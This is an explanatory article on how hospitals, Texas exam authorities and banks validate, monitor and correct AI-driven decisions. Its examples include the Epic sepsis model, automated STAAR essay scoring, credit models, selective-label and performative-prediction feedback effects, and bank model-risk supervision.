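# How hospitals, schools and banks monitor, review and correct AI-driven decisions

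## How AI-driven decisions are made and corrected in hospitals, schools and banks

An AI decision system consists of software that learns from data and makes or materially influences decisions about people, and the staff and procedures around that software. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, education authorities use them to score written exam answers, and banks use them to decide who gets credit. The systems make mistakes, and one that works well at first may work badly two years later because the patients or borrowers have changed. To find these mistakes, institutions test whether a model does its intended job before they use it (validation) and repeatedly check its inputs and results during use (monitoring). Staff can depart from an output (an override), and the people affected can sometimes ask for a review of their own case (an appeal). The provider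 is the company or team that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the hospital, exam authority or bank that uses it.

### A sepsis alert, an essay score and a refused loan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that reads vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor sees an alert. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic sets the model's design and inputs. The hospital then trains it on data from its own past patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across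 Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes for the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The hospital also picks the threshold and can turn the alerts off. Clinicians can ignore any alert, but patients have no part in these choices.

In Texas, a scoring engine supplied by a testing company gives the first mark to written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests. The Texas Education Agency, which deploys the engine, sends at least 25 percent of the answers to human scorers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that, to build the engine, the agency gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, and the software learned from them to mark as a human would. A long essay earns up to five points, three for developing and organising ideas and two for language. The mark matters to the student and to the school, whose public rating depends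 partly on test results. A school district can ask for a human to rescore an answer, which can change that student's mark, but only the agency and its contractor can change the engine.

A bank may build its own model to recommend whether to lend to a mid-sized company, making it both provider and deployer. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a lender that ran each new model of this kind on 100 existing client files before launch. Relationship managers who knew the clients compared the model's recommendations with their own, and the model team had to explain the disagreements before the bank approved the model. At another bank, an early model for raising credit limits gave unexpectedly different decisions after small changes in its inputs. Staff there now examine the cases near the cut-off before a model goes live. Applicants can complain or go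 elsewhere, but the bank sets the cut-off.

### Why the model is only part of the system

Researchers call these arrangements socio-technical because people, procedures and software produce the decision jointly, and a fault in any of them can make it wrong. The threshold a hospital sets is one example. At four US health systems, Wong and colleagues looked for the score at which the Epic model would catch 60% of septic patients. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At that threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

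Workload matters as much. At those thresholds, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, counting every 15-minute score above the threshold as an alert. A ward without enough time will start to disregard them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that even an accurate model can fail when its alerts reach the wrong role or come at the wrong moment. Alerts that reach the right staff at the right time seem to help. The evaluation behind *Digital Sepsis Alert*, from the UK health-research body ARC Northwest London, linked an alert to a 14% relative fall in hospital deaths among flagged patients, who were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The evaluation also studied how clinicians worked with the alert, and if the alert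 caused the fall in deaths, it did so through faster treatment.

Contracts determine who can examine how a model was built. Epic makes the full account of how it developed its sepsis model available only to customers, so most outsiders have to judge the model by its results. Outcomes also depend on how staff handle a model's predictions. At a global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, a fraud-detection model's predictions were technically sound, but alerts went to the wrong team or stayed open because no group was responsible for the next step. Customer-service staff sometimes called clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet checked. The main problem was the workflow, so the bank mapped it and reassigned responsibility at each step.

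That remedy is relevant to a dispute over who should be responsible for AI-assisted decisions. Some writers want to divide responsibility clearly among the parties, while others want the parties to share it. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, argue for joint accountability, partly to avoid scapegoating the clinician who acted last. The fraud case suggests that even when responsibility is shared, someone must have the job of taking the next step.

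### The correction process

An institution corrects an AI decision system by detecting an error, finding its cause, deciding on a change, making the change and checking that it worked. This correction process can fail at any step. The first version of the Epic sepsis model, released in 2018, illustrates most of these failures.

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the sepsis model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused the alerts within about a month of its first Covid-19 patient. Staff noticed the false alarms because they interrupted work, whereas a missed case produces no alert. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that the same version missed two-thirds of septic patients at a large academic centre, which only became known through an external validation study published three years after the model's release. Essay marks that are too low are also hard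 to detect, because they look like any other low mark until somebody contests them. In spring 2026, Texas districts contested nearly 65,000 results and won more than 13,300 higher scores, according to KRGV's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Those figures don't cover errors in answers that no district questioned.

The cause is hard to identify, even in a case as well documented as Michigan's. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the chair of the hospital committee that switched the model off, attributes the problem to drift, a change over time in the incoming data, or in their relation to outcomes, that can make a model less accurate. Drift can come from technology (a hospital adopts new diagnosis codes), from the population (a city hospital takes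 over rural practices) or from behaviour (a new payment rule leads doctors to record sepsis more often). In 2020, fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis because many feverish patients had Covid-19 instead.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before the first Covid-19 case and the third week after it. Over the same weeks, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so even a model that was working properly would have flagged a larger share of them. The total number of alerts also rose, by 43%. The cancelled operations cannot explain that increase, but an influx of very ill patients might. The study did not measure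 whether the alerts were correct. Michigan could switch off the alerts without knowing this, because its nurses could not cope with them either way. It would need to know to choose a lasting fix, because retraining the model helps with drift but does little if the alerts rose because more patients were very ill.

Someone with the authority to make the decision must then make it. Michigan had a committee with that authority. Elsewhere, the people who receive the evidence may only be able to advise, or they may have the authority to act but do nothing and record no reason.

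Making the change can depend on the provider. Epic released its second version in 2022, and it performed better than the first at all four health systems studied, according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 figures. But hospitals also have to install the new version, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running the original.

The last step is checking the new model, which the 2026 validation did using data from the period just after each health system switched versions. It found that the new model was better but that the burden of alerts was still heavy. One acknowledged weakness is that clinicians were already seeing the new alerts, which may have led them to order more of the tests and antibiotics that count as signs of sepsis and so made the model look better than it was. A large distortion is less likely because the number of sepsis cases stayed in line with earlier years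 at every site. The study was not designed to test whether fewer patients died.

### What makes a system correctable

A system is correctable when evidence of error reaches someone with the authority and practical means to change or stop it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on how institutions control the AI they depend on, breaks a similar idea, "authoritative corrigibility", into four requirements. People must have a way to record the evidence, and it must reach a responsible authority. The authority must give a reasoned response that others can review, and must have the practical power to carry out that response.

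Two imaginary hospitals in Tran's review show why the last requirement does not follow from the others. In one, an oversight committee has the authority to suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without the system. In the other, moving to a different system would be easy, but no one has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. The first situation is realistic. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the Epic model silently, side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care.

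A hospital that reviews a complaint and keeps its system can still be correctable in this sense if it documents its reasons and leaves the decision open to revision. A cancelled contract does not prove that anyone learned from an error, since the hospital may have cancelled because the price went up. Tran therefore looks for records that link a particular concern to a particular decision, and counts a tested migration to another system as better evidence than a contractual right to leave. The four requirements come from a synthesis of other people's research, mostly on national policy, and Tran has not tested them in hospitals or banks. They are useful as questions to put to an institution, but it is not yet known how well they predict which institutions will correct their errors.

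### Correcting the action or correcting the goal

Even an institution that meets all four requirements may correct the wrong thing. In the 1970s, the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error so that it can carry on with its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, the correction involves "the modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives" (1978, quoted in the essay *Chris Argyris*). *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) gives the example of a thermostat set to 68°F. Turning the heat on and off to maintain that temperature is single-loop learning, while reconsidering whether 68°F is the right setting would be double-loop learning.

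Epic's sepsis model has had both its alert threshold and its outcome label corrected. The label is the later fact against which each prediction is checked. Epic trained the first version on hospital billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment the clinician intervened, MedCity News (2021) reported. Worse, the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already begun treatment. A hospital with too many alerts could raise its threshold, and one that was missing patients could lower it. Both are single-loop corrections, which don't address whether a billing code is a good sign that someone had sepsis. For the second version, Epic changed the label to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with failing organs. Because training fits a model only to its label, this changed what the software was for, even if the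 aim was still to catch sepsis early. Hospitals could adjust the threshold themselves, but the first version came with fixed coefficients, so a new label had to come from Epic.

Argyris thought that quality control systems and their audits were built for single-loop learning, and that errors become much harder to correct when correcting them would get a person or department into trouble. If he was right, much of the oversight that institutions now place on AI will work well for adjusting thresholds but poorly for questioning labels. The evidence for the wider theory is thin, and most of it comes from Argyris and close associates. On AI, the literature review *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) concludes that most firms at best correct individual errors without redesigning how staff and software work together, but it notes that none of the papers it covers measured such learning at the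 level of a whole firm.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) offers a more practical test for organisations, which, according to the paper, tend to respond to a failure by adding another prohibition. The test is whether the variables already in use can explain the failure. If they can, a boundary may need to move; if not, the system lacks a variable, and adding another rule will not fix that.

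### When the outcome arrives

How fast an institution can learn depends on when the outcome label arrives, which varies greatly between sectors. In acute care it takes hours or days. Among the patients Dutta and colleagues studied, half of those who developed sepsis met the Sepsis-3 definition within 4.1 hours of arrival, though the median was 35 hours for patients admitted directly to a ward. These labels miss some cases. When hospitals compute Sepsis-3 from their records, they require that someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated is counted as not having sepsis. The number of cases also depends on the definition. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, 2.9% involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under the definition US health authorities use for surveillance and 1.2% under the one for hospital quality reporting. A timely alert may also lead to treatment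 that prevents the predicted event, which makes a correct warning look false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines such feedback effects.

A bank cannot be sure that a loan was good until the term ends, because the borrower may default in the second month or the third year. A refused applicant leaves no repayment record with the bank, so it rarely learns which refusals were mistaken.

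No later event shows what mark an essay should have received. Texas checks its scoring engine against the marks of human scorers, which arrive within the scoring period, and a 2024 study by the Texas Education Agency found that every question met its performance criteria on this measure. The comparison is quick and the agency can repeat it daily, but it only compares one judgement with another. When a rescored essay gains a point, it shows that a person and the engine disagreed. It may well also show that the engine was wrong, but only if the second reader's mark is accepted as correct.

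These differences limit checks of calibration, a basic test of any model that estimates risk. A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of sepsis develop it. A model can rank people well without being calibrated. Dutta and colleagues found that the Epic model had an 89% chance of scoring a random septic patient above a random patient without sepsis, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Ranking may be enough for deciding whom to examine first, but a bank that sets its interest rates by the expected share of defaults needs accurate percentages, and drift can make these wrong without changing the ranking. A busy hospital can compare predicted with observed sepsis within weeks, while a bank that predicts default over three years has to wait three years for the full count and keeps lending on the same model in the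 meantime.

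## Theory and simulation: how a system in use distorts the data needed to correct it

Outcomes arrive slowly, and even then they often don't show how good the predictions were, because the system's own decisions affect which outcomes occur and which ones the institution sees. These feedback effects make correction harder, since institutions look for errors in the same records they use to retrain their models. The evidence consists mostly of proofs and of simulations on old hospital and credit data. It shows what can go wrong under stated assumptions, but rarely how often this happens in practice.

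### Selective labels and the refused applicant

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and grants 600 loans, of which 30 default, a rate of 5%. Its records can't show whether the rate among the 400 people it refused would have been 10% or 50%. If its model wrongly treats market traders as bad risks, the bank refuses them, and retraining the model on the granted loans can't correct the error because no trader had the chance to repay. The bank does discover the opposite error, when someone it wrongly judged a good risk defaults. A bank that corrects only the errors it can see may therefore become steadily stricter, with no sign that it has gone too far.

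Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this as the selective labels problem in 2017, using bail decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back for trial. Detention therefore removes the outcome that a risk model is supposed to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Any test on the remaining cases measures the model's error only among released defendants, or among accepted borrowers. The model's estimate is also narrower than its users may suppose. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the model estimates how likely an outcome is for someone whom a human already expected to have it. For a lender, that means the chance of repayment among people whom a loan officer already thought would repay.

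*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in laboratory testing, diagnosis, student placement and credit. Missing data can be harder to notice in medicine, because a bank knows whose repayments it is missing, while a patient whom nobody tested may appear in the data as free of the disease, much like the untreated sepsis cases that Sepsis-3 misses. If doctors believe that a disease is rare in women and test fewer women for it, the records will show fewer cases in women and seem to confirm the belief. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* argues that unequal diagnosis rates can in this way contribute to growing diagnostic errors.

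The bail researchers got around part of the problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. The lenient judges' files therefore contain outcomes for the kind of defendant whom stricter judges detain. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea with instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses this chance variation to separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it. A bank could do the same with its loan officers if applications reached them at random. But once it replaces the officers with one model and one cut-off, similar applicants all get the same answer and the variation disappears.

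Leniency doesn't help with people whom everyone refuses. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there are few or no outcomes to compare. One proposal is to assume that unanimous refusals were correct and to record a bad outcome for those cases. This is reasonable if the experts have good grounds for agreeing, but if all of a bank's officers share a mistaken view of market traders, the training data will include their mistake.

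Lenders have long tried to make up for missing outcomes with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and using the estimates to build or test a model. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) mentions three families of methods: adding refused cases to the data with inferred outcomes, giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants, and extending the pattern found among accepted borrowers to the rest. These methods generally have to assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar files. The assumption fails when an officer refused someone for a good reason that was not recorded in the file.

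Checking a lender's rejections with a model trained on its approvals can be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, applied a scorecard trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated none of them low-risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections were "grounded in genuine credit risk indicators". But the test included no repayment data for the rejected applicants, so it shows only that the scorecard and the earlier underwriters tend to agree. That is unsurprising, because the scorecard learned only from applicants the underwriters had approved.

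More careful reject inference seems to help only a little. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) developed a form that infers outcomes only for selected refused applicants, and found only modest potential to improve scorecards. Correcting how models are evaluated was much more promising. A bank that compares two models only on accepted borrowers may pick the one that does worse across all applicants, and a better test can prevent this even if the training data stay the same.

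### When successful treatment hides the risk

Hospitals usually observe a patient's outcome, but successful treatment may have changed it. Suppose 1,000 patients a year come in with the same pattern of vital signs, and 20% would deteriorate without treatment. The hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 15%, and the treatment halves the risk. The first model, trained on records from before the hospital had any model, correctly predicts a 20% risk for these patients. Staff treat them all, and 100 deteriorate instead of 200.

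The records now show a risk of 10%. A routine calibration check shows that the model predicts twice as many events as occur, so the data team retrains it on the latest year. The new model predicts a 10% risk for the same patients, which is below the threshold, so nobody treats them and 200 deteriorate. Retraining on that year brings the prediction back to 20%, and the cycle starts again. Pooling the years doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then fluctuates around 15% and the hospital treats these patients in some years but not in others. Each model correctly fits the previous year's data, but using it changes the data for the next year.

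Lenert, Matheny and Walsh conclude in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* that the more a model and the treatments used with it improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting may not be the best response, and recommend including the treatments in the model.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated how large the effect could be. Using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they simulated the use of predictive models, varying how often clinicians followed the advice and how well the treatment worked. They set a mortality model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one round of retraining, specificity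 fell by 9% to 39%, so the model raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

One model can also distort the data used to build another. When the simulated hospitals used a model for acute kidney injury and then built a mortality model from the resulting records, the mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Some patients with dangerous-looking test results had survived because of the kidney alert, which weakened the link between such results and death in the records. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

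The wide ranges come from the assumptions about clinicians and treatments, and a real hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions hold. The study covered only models that give a yes-or-no answer from tabular data. Within those limits, Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. This is a problem for the many institutions that normally retrain a model when its accuracy declines.

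### Predictions that make themselves true

In the sepsis-like examples above, a prediction of trouble brings extra help. When help is scarce or burdensome, an institution may instead give it to the people it expects to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre keeps treating patients who gain nothing and stops treating those who would have benefited.

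An invented example shows why the centre might not notice the harm. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 25% without it. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more in every hundred of them die within six months, but the AUC rises from 60% to 68%.

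A school could produce the same result by giving its few tutoring places to the pupils most likely to pass. The others would fail more often, as the model had predicted.

Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on whom the institution treats and what it did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups and either everyone or no one got the treatment before. Only one group's treatment then changes, so a change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes have moved away from or towards the other group's.

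| Whom staff treat with the model | Who got the treatment before | If AUC rises, the model | If AUC falls, the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | did harm | did good |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | did good | did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | did good | did harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | did harm | did good |

An alert that prompts a new treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row, where a fall in accuracy indicates that the alert is helping. A hospital that switched it off because its AUC had dropped would be withdrawing a useful tool. In numerical experiments, the harmful cases appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Real hospitals seldom fit the table's assumptions exactly, because usually some patients were already getting the treatment before the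 model was introduced and others weren't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging models that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial, and advise against using it in place of one.

A calibration check would at least have alerted the cancer centre, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survived. But calibration also fails when a treatment succeeds, as it did when the hospital's 20% became 10%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for every group of patients, the treatment stays the same or the change does not affect outcomes. A model that guides treatment and remains perfectly calibrated has therefore not changed those outcomes. The cancer centre could restore calibration by retraining the model, but the model would then correctly predict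 25% survival for patients the centre has stopped treating.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds of retraining a model on records that its own predictions had influenced. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, about 10% of whom had died. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor believed it, the patient received palliative care and died, so the false alarm was recorded as a correct prediction. Missed deaths did not distort the records in this way, because the simulation assumed that those patients would have died despite treatment.

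At the start, one version of the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. When doctors trusted it fully, that false-positive rate rose with each update, while the AUC stayed stable. The false labels moved the line between predicted death and predicted survival without much changing how the model ranked patients. After every update, the team reset the threshold to bring the rate back to 20%, but it had to rely on records containing the false labels, and the true rate among new patients was higher.

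Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but with feedback the older model did better. Updates that used only the latest data did worst. Keeping older records in the training set slowed the damage, as did having doctors follow the model only part of the time. The most effective repair was to delete every new case the model had flagged and retrain on the rest. This worked almost as well as an ideal correction that removed only the false labels, but it also discarded all the deaths the model had predicted correctly.

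Adam and colleagues rightly call their scenario a worst case, because it assumes that the patient dies whenever a false alarm is believed. The direction of the effect depends less on that assumption than its size does. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), describes the end point as a model that predicts its own outputs instead of the outcome. It reports that various learning techniques could not handle labels corrupted in this systematic way.

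### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes such effects in a common mathematical form. In one example, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The distribution of the data therefore depends on the model in use, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that it is fixed. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when the institution makes decisions with model θ. The loss function ℓ(Z; θ) gives the penalty for the model's error on a case Z.

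Retraining means choosing, in each round, the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If this procedure returns the model it started from, the model is performatively stable. Further retraining then changes nothing, because the model already fits the outcomes that its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, for example, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model.

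The hospital with the 15% threshold does not meet the condition. A tiny change in predicted risk, from 14.9% to 15.1%, switches treatment on for all 1,000 patients, so no finite ε can bound the response. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 20% and 10% forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an almost identical example that alternates between 0 and 1. In a hospital with more varied patients, a small change in the model would move only a few of them across the threshold, so the response would be smoother.

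Later work has made stability easier to reach, which helps institutions that want to escape endless retraining. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on earlier snapshots of the data as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees to more loss functions, including log-loss, which lenders minimise when they fit a standard logistic scorecard.

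*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can be the worst one available. In a one-number version of the paper's example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, its use produces data equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data. Here ε is 0.75 and β and γ are both 1, so the condition for settling holds. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and approaches the stable model at 0. But each model's loss on the data it produces itself is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round of retraining therefore increases this loss, even though it improves the fit to the previous round's data.

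Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and best models lie close together when changing the model changes the data only slightly. For stronger effects, Miller and colleagues propose that an institution estimate how the data distribution D(θ) changes with the model's parameters θ, then choose the model with the lowest loss on the data that result from its own use. To make that estimate, the institution has to try different models on real people.

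The best model in this sense is only the most accurate one. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a score influences a coin that has a bias of μ without feedback, and ε is the strength of the feedback. The stable model sets θ to μ/(1 − ε), while the most accurate one sets it to μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, these come to 0.25 and 0.33. The most accurate model exaggerates the bias because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. In principle, a hospital could minimise this kind of prediction error by making its patients' deaths more predictable, which is why van Amsterdam and colleagues want evaluation to start from patients' outcomes.

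### Recording treatments and modelling their effects

The most modest remedy is to record what staff did. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record model use to keep predictive modelling viable, and Vaid recommended that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. In the example with 1,000 patients, if staff had recorded that all of them got treatment, the data team would not have mistaken 10% for the untreated risk. If trials had also shown that the treatment halves the risk, the team could have worked back to 20%. Keeping such a record is difficult because it must show whether a clinician saw the alert and whether the alert changed the treatment. A clinician who was already worried about the patient may not know whether it did.

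With such records a hospital can try to build a causal model, which predicts the risk under each treatment option. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) argue that models meant to guide treatment need to work this way. For the patients in the example, the model would estimate a risk of 20% without treatment and 10% with it, and it would still give the 20% estimate after a year of successful treatment.

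Doctors choose to treat the patients who look worst, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even when the treatment works. A causal model can adjust for this only if the records contain whatever the doctors reacted to, and they may omit signs such as a patient's grey face. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore say that causal methods need either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or observational data in which nothing important is missing. Hospitals also have little guidance on what to do after launch. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* found in 2025 that evidence and established frameworks for updating such models were scarce.

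### Hold-outs and randomised approvals

Randomisation deals with missing information because chance alone decides which cases the model doesn't influence. A hospital could hide the model's score from staff for a random group of patients (a hold-out). A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. These cases show what happens without the model's influence, and the institution can use them to test the current model and train the next.

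By a rough calculation, a hospital needs about 680 patients to measure a 20% risk to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. If those patients got no treatment at all, about 68 more of them would deteriorate than if staff had seen the alerts and acted. Fewer would be harmed in a real hold-out, because staff would still treat the patients they recognised as ill. But the hold-out would measure the risk under ordinary care, so a team that needs the untreated risk would still have to estimate it.

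Suppose the bank randomly approves 500 applicants it would otherwise refuse and lends each of them $5,000. If 30% default and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, it loses $450,000, minus the interest from those who repay. It learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about four percentage points, but if only 20 of the 500 are market traders, it learns very little about them.

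Hospitals can randomise staff instead of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard the best test of whether a model helps as a cluster trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others don't. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is cheaper but cannot separate the model's effect from other changes at the same time. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, also points out this weakness. It cites the cluster trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that draws on concerns entered by nurses. Preliminary results suggest that CONCERN reduced deaths by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%. This is good evidence about the system, but the evidence on whether hold-outs can keep a model sound through years of retraining is still mainly theoretical.

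### The objection to randomising help and credit

Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised decisions, even if randomisation solved the feedback problem. They argue that clinicians who saw different predictions for two similar patients would stop trusting the model. A cluster trial avoids much of this problem because each clinician either has the model or does not.

The moral objection is harder to meet, because a patient in a hold-out goes without a warning that might have saved them, and the benefit goes to later patients. One reply is that nobody knows whether an alert helps until someone has made the comparison. In the radiotherapy example, the patients left out of the new policy would have fared better. This is a strong argument for a trial before a hospital adopts a model everywhere, but it weakens as evidence comes in. Once a trial has shown that an alert cuts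 deaths by a third, a permanent hold-out is very hard to defend. The hospital could still give each patient one of two versions of the alert and compare the results, or randomise only patients close to the threshold, for whom the value of an alert is most in doubt. Neither design would measure the untreated risk of the sickest patients.

Lending at random raises a different problem, because the bank gives the selected applicants loans they would otherwise not have had, and those who cannot repay end up in debt with a damaged credit record. The bank can limit this harm by keeping the loans small and writing off the losses. Some would also call it unfair that a lottery decides between two applicants with identical files. But the existing policy also harms the people it wrongly refuses, who cannot prove that they would have repaid. Appeals cannot replace the experiment, because the people who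 appeal are not a random sample of those refused.

Random approvals are cheapest just below the cut-off, where predicted default rates are lowest among refused applicants. Approvals there also help the bank decide whether to move the cut-off slightly. But if the model wrongly scores market traders far below it, loans to borderline applicants will not reveal the error. To find it, the bank has to lend to some people whom the model rates as bad risks.

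## Supervisory texts in banking: how models are validated, challenged and monitored

US bank supervisors issued instructions for examining credit scoring models as early as 1997, and since 2011 they have set out a full procedure, which banks call model risk management, for checking models. Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their texts are good evidence of what supervisors want and which failings they can punish, but they don't show how many banks follow the procedure or how many errors it catches.

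### One credit model, from inventory to audit

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model for personal loans. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default within a year, and the bank refuses anyone with an estimate above 8%. The bank first enters the model in its inventory. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists what an entry should contain, including the model's owner, developer, reviewer and approver, its data sources, approved uses and known limitations, and the date of its next review. If a credit bureau later admits that it supplied wrong data, the bank can look up which models used that data.

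Next the bank rates the model. The three US agencies' current joint guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known to bankers as SR 26-2, bases the rating partly on materiality, which combines the model's exposure (for example, the size of the loan portfolio it affects) with the importance of its purpose. The bank also considers inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity, the number of critical assumptions and the weakness of the data. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material. The bank would fully validate, challenge and monitor a complex model that governs $3 billion of loans.

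The rating measures how much the model matters to the bank, which may differ from how much it matters to applicants. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. A model that wrongly refuses 2,000 small loans a year costs a large bank only some interest income, so the bank could rate it immaterial. OSFI lists effects on customers among the factors a rating should reflect.

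People who did not build the model then review its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. They might ask why the developers included an applicant's type of employment, or how the model can assess market traders if the bank has refused nearly all of them. Economic theory gives little guidance on how thousands of small decision trees should combine, so for some models SR 26-2 accepts other evidence, such as a comparison with a simpler model or measures of which inputs drive the output. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

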